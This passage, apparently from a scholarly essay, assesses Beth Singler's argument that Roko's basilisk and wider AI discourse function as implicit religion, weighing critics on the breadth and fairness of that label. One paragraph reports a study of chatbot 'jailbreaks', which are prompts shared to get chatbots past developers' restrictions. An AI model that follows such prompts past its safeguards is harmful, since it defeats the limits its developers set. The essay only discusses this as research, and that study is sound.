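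Singler's point about liminality fits the nervous jokes she collected from Twitter after Boston Dynamics released a video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles. It fits LessWrong less well, because users there had discussed machine minds for years, so a mind in a machine was less out of place than almost anywhere else. The basilisk's position in time is still odd, and liminality does capture that. But a threat of torture is frightening even if it confuses no categories. In the 2016 survey, people with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, were much more likely to report anxiety about the basilisk, which suggests that personal vulnerability contributed a good deal to that anxiety.

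### Rationalist atheism from the inside

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a sympathetic account of what atheism means to Yudkowsky and the rationalists he influenced. He writes that many early rationalists learned their core lessons by disagreeing with theists, often including their parents. Yudkowsky's parents were Orthodox Jews. Carlsmith calls the belief that no perfect God exists "shallow atheism". "Deep atheism" extends the same distrust to nature, teachers, institutions and even intelligence. Without a good God behind the world, nothing guarantees that what is real will be good, or that a very intelligent being will be kind. A deep atheist thinks people who expect this kindness are repeating the theist's mistake of believing what they would like to be true.

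If Carlsmith is right, these rationalists most feared an AI that would be indifferent to people and destroy them in pursuit of some unrelated goal, and they were not waiting for a machine to save them. The basilisk is a strange product of such a culture because it takes a close interest in what each person did.

Carlsmith's account only partly answers Singler. He is interpreting Yudkowsky's writing and drawing on his own acquaintance with rationalists, and he doesn't discuss the basilisk. Some of what he describes supports her reading. People who worked out their views by arguing with believers may owe many of their questions to religion, even if they reject its answers. When Yudkowsky's brother died at nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote of a rage that would "burn down God on Its throne, if any God existed".

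Carlsmith thinks that many rationalists treat facing the truth as "something bordering on sacred" and would refuse a life of pleasant illusions even if the illusions did not hinder their other goals. He recalls a winter solstice gathering where speakers told a gloomy audience that things might not turn out all right, and he was grateful that they offered no comfort without evidence. A community meeting at midwinter to honour a shared commitment is closer to what Bailey meant by implicit religion than Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that most of the community rejected.

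## Later fieldwork and the dispute over the label

Singler's 2019 article about LessWrong also describes a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, where she met people with similar hopes. A philosophical society that she does not name, started by undergraduates, ran the conference. About 60 people came, most of them young white men studying philosophy or science. The society wanted to use rational enquiry to find one basic rule that could guide every other ethical decision.

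Singler published this account after the basilisk article, but the conference took place earlier. She mentions that the Go champion Lee Sedol was losing to the computer program AlphaGo at the time, which dates the conference to March 2016, two months before she first presented her work on the basilisk. The conference may therefore have helped form her thesis and can't serve as a later test of it.

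One speaker argued that people have an ethical duty to eliminate suffering, and proposed using technology to make humans happier from birth. The audience brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. The speaker replied that Huxley's society was stagnant, but happier people would be more active and eager to explore. The discussion then turned to how humans might leave Earth and become unrecognisable as humans. Singler compares these hopes with the new world and glorified bodies of the apocalypses Geraci studied.

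In a session for newcomers, Singler suggested that the search for an ultimate ground of ethics sounded rather like religious talk of God as the basis of morality. The participants strongly denied the resemblance. She still concluded that transhumanist groups draw on religious language and framings, "perhaps unconsciously".

The conference fits her wider claim that hopes of salvation appear in avowedly secular places. It has less to do with the basilisk, because nobody in her account described a being that judges or punishes. She compared a principle with God, but many secular philosophers have also looked for a foundation for ethics.

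### From tweets to chatbot gods

In *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), Singler turned from futurists to ordinary social media users. She searched Twitter for the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. People used the phrase when their videos did well, when Spotify recommended music they liked, or when an app sent them good work. Other tweets gave no context, added religious content such as prayer emojis, complained of not being blessed by the algorithm, or referred to science fiction. Use of the phrase peaked in March 2018, after a Twitter executive reported hearing it from a Lyft driver.

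Singler takes the tweets as signs of thinking about AI "in an implicitly religious way", though she acknowledges that the phrase they use is rare. In the earliest one she found, a joke about chewing gum, the writer predicts that the algorithm will bless the Trident brand's updates because Trident has money, which is a worldly explanation.

The tweets show people talking about software as an agent that hands out favours, which is somewhat relevant to the claim that people expect AI to be "a being with agency". But the users were talking about existing programs, and promoting a video is different from judging someone's life. The borrowing from religion is also easier to establish here than with the basilisk, since "blessed" is a religious word, though the users may have borrowed only the word.

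Singler's book *Religion and AI: An Introduction* (2024) covers both explicit and implicit religion. *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion* (Singler and Eiviler, 2025) describes the book's twenty case studies. The first half covers how established religions reject, adopt or adapt to AI, which is a different subject from the basilisk. The second half returns to implicit religion in AI and transhumanism.

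The 2025 chapter also places the basilisk article in Bailey's tradition, a link the article itself does not make explicitly. The chapter describes online thought experiments that "replicated earlier religious debates in their structure and imagery", which restates the article's thesis without adding evidence for it.

The chapter's account of a 2023 study is more useful. Singler collected online answers to the question "Will AI create a religion?" Some people said no, because they thought religions come from a lack of intelligence or rationality. Others said yes, because AI would be just like us and share that lack. Both groups saw religion as a failure of reason, so the boundary Singler described in her work on LessWrong also exists elsewhere.

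Some people openly treat AI as divine. In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, Singler recalls the engineer Anthony Levandowski, whose church was called Way of the Future. He argued in 2017 that an AI that can do everything a god can do is effectively a god.

In an essay for the Sea of Faith Network, Singler describes people who believe they have already met divine beings through chatbots. In 2023 Matthew Watkins and Jessica Rumbelow found that certain odd fragments of text made a language model produce unsettling replies. Images generated from the fragments seemed to show a dark "troll god" and a goddess of light. Watkins knew that one fragment might simply be the name of a cryptocurrency expert in the training data, but still thought something transcendent was happening. He coined the term "LLM theism", after the large language models behind chatbots. A small community has formed around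 the idea, with AI-generated priestesses and professors of theology. Singler published a chapter on it in 2026.

These believers know they are being religious, so they are not examples of implicit religion. They show that people can worship an AI, but not that anyone on LessWrong did. They look for messages from their goddess, whereas Yudkowsky told his readers to stop thinking about the blackmailer.

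A 2024 paper by Singler and the roboticist Murray Shanahan offers a closer parallel to the basilisk. They studied "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot past its developer's restrictions, including one from LessWrong. They say some people who share such prompts treat the benevolent AI they imagine as though it already existed, hoping to bring it about. Singler and Shanahan borrow the philosopher Nick Land's word "hyperstition" for an idea that helps to make itself true. Roko's AI would also be created by people acting on the idea of it, though out of fear.

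### Whether the label is too broad

The study of tweets drew an objection that applies to implicit religion in general. If a figure of speech is enough to show implicit religion, almost everyone has one. In *AI Gods, Jeans Gods, and Thrift Gods*, Singler (2023) recalls a student who asked what she would make of someone saying, on a night out, "those jeans are really blessing you", which nobody would take to mean that the speaker worshipped jeans. Marta Kołodziejska, one of four scholars who responded to the study in a special issue, made a similar point about shoppers who say the "thrift gods" have blessed them with a bargain.

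Singler answered that people know what jeans do, so they know what the compliment means. AI has no settled identity, since it is a technology, a field of research and an imagined future being, and she thinks this uncertainty attracts theological language. She considered the thrift gods a weaker counterexample, because people have long attributed luck to gods. In her view, the joke is therefore another survival of theism.

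This answer makes the problem worse. Kołodziejska had offered the thrift gods as something that plainly isn't religious belief, but Singler fitted them into the concept anyway. If the concept can include its own counterexamples, something else has to limit what it covers.

Singler and Eiviler point out that algorithms affect people's finances, their health and what happens on battlefields, while the thrift gods affect very little. But this is a difference in power, and Bailey's "intensive concerns" are the concerns of people. A bank's software can refuse a mortgage to someone who never thinks about the software.

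Kołodziejska also criticised the study's methods and its brief treatment of irony. Singler accepted that her description of the method was a weakness, and said that some tweets came with no context to explain them. She added that some of the newer tweets were her own, which would make it hard to tell whether the phrase was spreading.

A stricter definition of religion would solve the problem of breadth. Horváth and Lovász, in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, discuss one from Boris Rähme, who associates religion with a desire for transcendence and a commitment to supernatural beings or to impersonal processes with a moral purpose. He finds too little of the supernatural in most transhumanism and prefers to call it an ideology. The basilisk would probably fail his test too, because engineers would have to build its AI, and even an enormously powerful AI would have to obey the laws of physics.

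This test also rules out most of what Bailey wanted to study, including the lifeboat volunteer, who has no supernatural beliefs about lifeboats. Bailey's concept has to be broad because he wanted to find out what people live by when they don't believe in gods, and a definition that requires gods would exclude them. This is a fair defence of using the concept to choose what to study. It is weaker when a scholar presents implicit religion as a finding, because readers then need to know what the scholar would have accepted as evidence of its absence.

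### Calling people religious when they deny it

Horváth and Lovász, writing in the journal Zygon (2026), draw instead on the philosopher William James. James defined religion by what individuals feel and do in relation to "whatever they may consider the divine". He thought mystical experiences were at its core and gave them four marks. They are hard to put into words, seem to reveal some truth, pass quickly, and make people feel passive.

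The abstract presents the paper as a case for considering transhumanism a religion, but the paper concludes more cautiously that transhumanism can function as one insofar as it produces such experiences. The main evidence comes from Mormon Transhumanists, including a mother who felt love and gratitude for the hospital machines that had saved her and her son. But Mormon Transhumanists already belong to a religious tradition, so their experiences reveal little about atheist transhumanists.

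James's definition depends on what the person considers divine, so a person's denial that their belief is religious counts against the label. By this definition the basilisk is a poor candidate for religion, because most forum members did not regard Roko's AI as a god. The idea was also a long written argument, whereas James thought mystical experience could not be put into words. A few of the people who worried for years might have had experiences that James would call religious, but nobody seems to have asked them.

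Horváth and Lovász also object to the term "implicit religion" because it can devalue the experience of the people scholars apply it to. They mainly criticize Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who describes transhumanism as both a secular faith and a new religious movement. They say she writes polemically, presenting transhumanism as a poor substitute for religion and transhumanists as unaware that it is one.

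People can be wrong when they deny something about themselves, as when a man insists that he has no accent but others can hear it. Similarly, a scholar can find the form of Pascal's wager in an argument whether or not its author agrees. But if the claim is that a person trusts, fears or worships something, that person's own account is important evidence, though not decisive.

Singler's remark about the transhumanists is mostly of the first kind, since it concerns their language and framings. The word "unconsciously" makes the remark harder to test. If agreement would have confirmed the likeness and denial only shows that the participants are unaware of it, nothing they said could have counted against her.

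The religion scholar Fryderyk Kwiatkowski makes a stronger claim about attitudes in *Punished by the Future*, a 2026 conference abstract. He calls the basilisk a "vernacular theology", roughly a theology that people make for themselves outside religious institutions. He draws on the idea of implicit religion in stories about AI, though the abstract does not name Singler. He sees the basilisk as a dark counterpart to Silicon Valley's utopian hopes, one in which a person's worth depends entirely on their usefulness to the machine. He argues that the story shows how online communities "ritualize the surrender of human agency".

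His point that the basilisk extends moral obligation across time fits the donors well, since they gave up money now for a distant future. The surrender is harder to find, because most people who answered the 2016 survey's question about Roko's argument rejected it. Kwiatkowski plans to use discussions in rationalist communities and threads of reactions to the basilisk. These could include people who did give in, but the abstract doesn't quote any.

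Another approach is to study what people set apart as special, without first deciding what counts as religious. AI and Faith applies this idea, from the religion scholar Ann Taves, to technologies that people revere, trust, fear or surround with taboos. LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk looks a little like a taboo, though one man imposed it and members joked about it.

### Religious form and truth

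Suppose a man expects a flood because he grew up with the story of Noah, and he happens to live below a dam. The story may explain why he worries more than his neighbours do, and if it is his only reason, he should worry less. But somebody has to inspect the dam to find out whether he is in danger.

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan finds many religious echoes in debates about AI. For example, medieval theologians distinguished what God could do with unlimited power from what God does within the moral and natural order. Moynihan compares this with the distinction between an AI that could do anything and one that acts in line with human interests. Yet he insists that the echoes do not make the dangers unreal. He thinks they should make people wary of particular distortions, such as the hope that a well-designed AI will bring history to a perfect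 and final state.

Moynihan notes that people often use "secular religion" as an insult. Commentators have described the quarrel between those who want to speed up AI and those who want to slow it down as a religious schism. Opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics, though the insult has no bearing on how much the planet will warm.

The philosopher Emile Torres also uses the term as an accusation, but directs it at people who promise a glorious "intelligence age" rather than at warnings of disaster. Torres attributes that promise to atheists whose lives lacked the meaning religion used to provide. In The Immanent Frame, the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns objects that trying to rescue people from a delusion usually hides more than it reveals. She considers the term "not a gotcha but a guidepost" that scholars can use to decide where to look.

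Kate Crawford, who writes about the social costs of AI, makes a different complaint, arguing that visions of AI as saviour or destroyer draw attention away from the companies that own it and from the workers and natural resources they use. This is a good reason to study those companies, but it doesn't make the visions false, because a company that exploits people today can still build something dangerous later.

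Singler told Farsight that her position is "always methodologically agnostic", meaning that as a scholar she leaves open whether the beliefs she studies are true. She does not want to debunk them, though in the same interview she departed mildly from this neutrality by calling the basilisk's logic "very convoluted".

Singler has been less neutral on larger questions. The scholar Randall Reed had suggested that a superintelligent AI might actually gain god-like power and endanger humanity. Singler replied that he was missing how far such scenarios are "products of apocalyptic scientistic cultures themselves". Her reply was about where the idea came from, which doesn't settle whether it is correct.

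Singler and Eiviler combine agnosticism with a "hermeneutic of suspicion", a habit of looking for what lies behind a story. They hope this approach will defuse accounts of AI that obscure more immediate ethical problems. They also call an open letter calling for a pause in AI development "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds the hype it attacks. But the sentence about extinction risk that they attribute to the letter comes from a separate Center for AI Safety statement that did not call for a pause.

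Singler says openly that she prefers not to use large language models, because she thinks they are built on plagiarism, and that she objects to AI's environmental harm and its reliance on poorly paid labour. These opinions show that her declared neutrality is a method, and one she doesn't always follow. They don't undermine her comparison between the basilisk and older religious arguments, which readers can check for themselves.

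Moynihan retells an older dispute that bears on Singler's claim that the basilisk owes a debt to religion. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was only Christian eschatology in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea that took over an old role. In his view, Christianity had taught people to expect an account of where history was going, and progress provided one when the apocalypse kept failing to arrive.

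Blumenberg's model suggests a reading of the basilisk that Singler's word "debt" does not quite capture. Roko could have built the argument entirely from decision theory and the forum's own debates, and it could still have caught people's attention because it answered a question religion had taught them to ask, about who will judge them in the end. This would explain why some members recognised it from Sunday school. This explanation would be hard to prove, since people who have never been to church also worry about being judged.

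Moynihan also distinguishes an apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe by giving the good and the wicked what they deserve, from extinction, which ends that order and leaves nobody to care. The indifferent machine that Carlsmith's rationalists dread would bring extinction. The basilisk is much closer to an apocalypse because it sorts donors by how much they gave. Even a convincing religious reading of it would therefore not automatically extend to the wider fear of AI.
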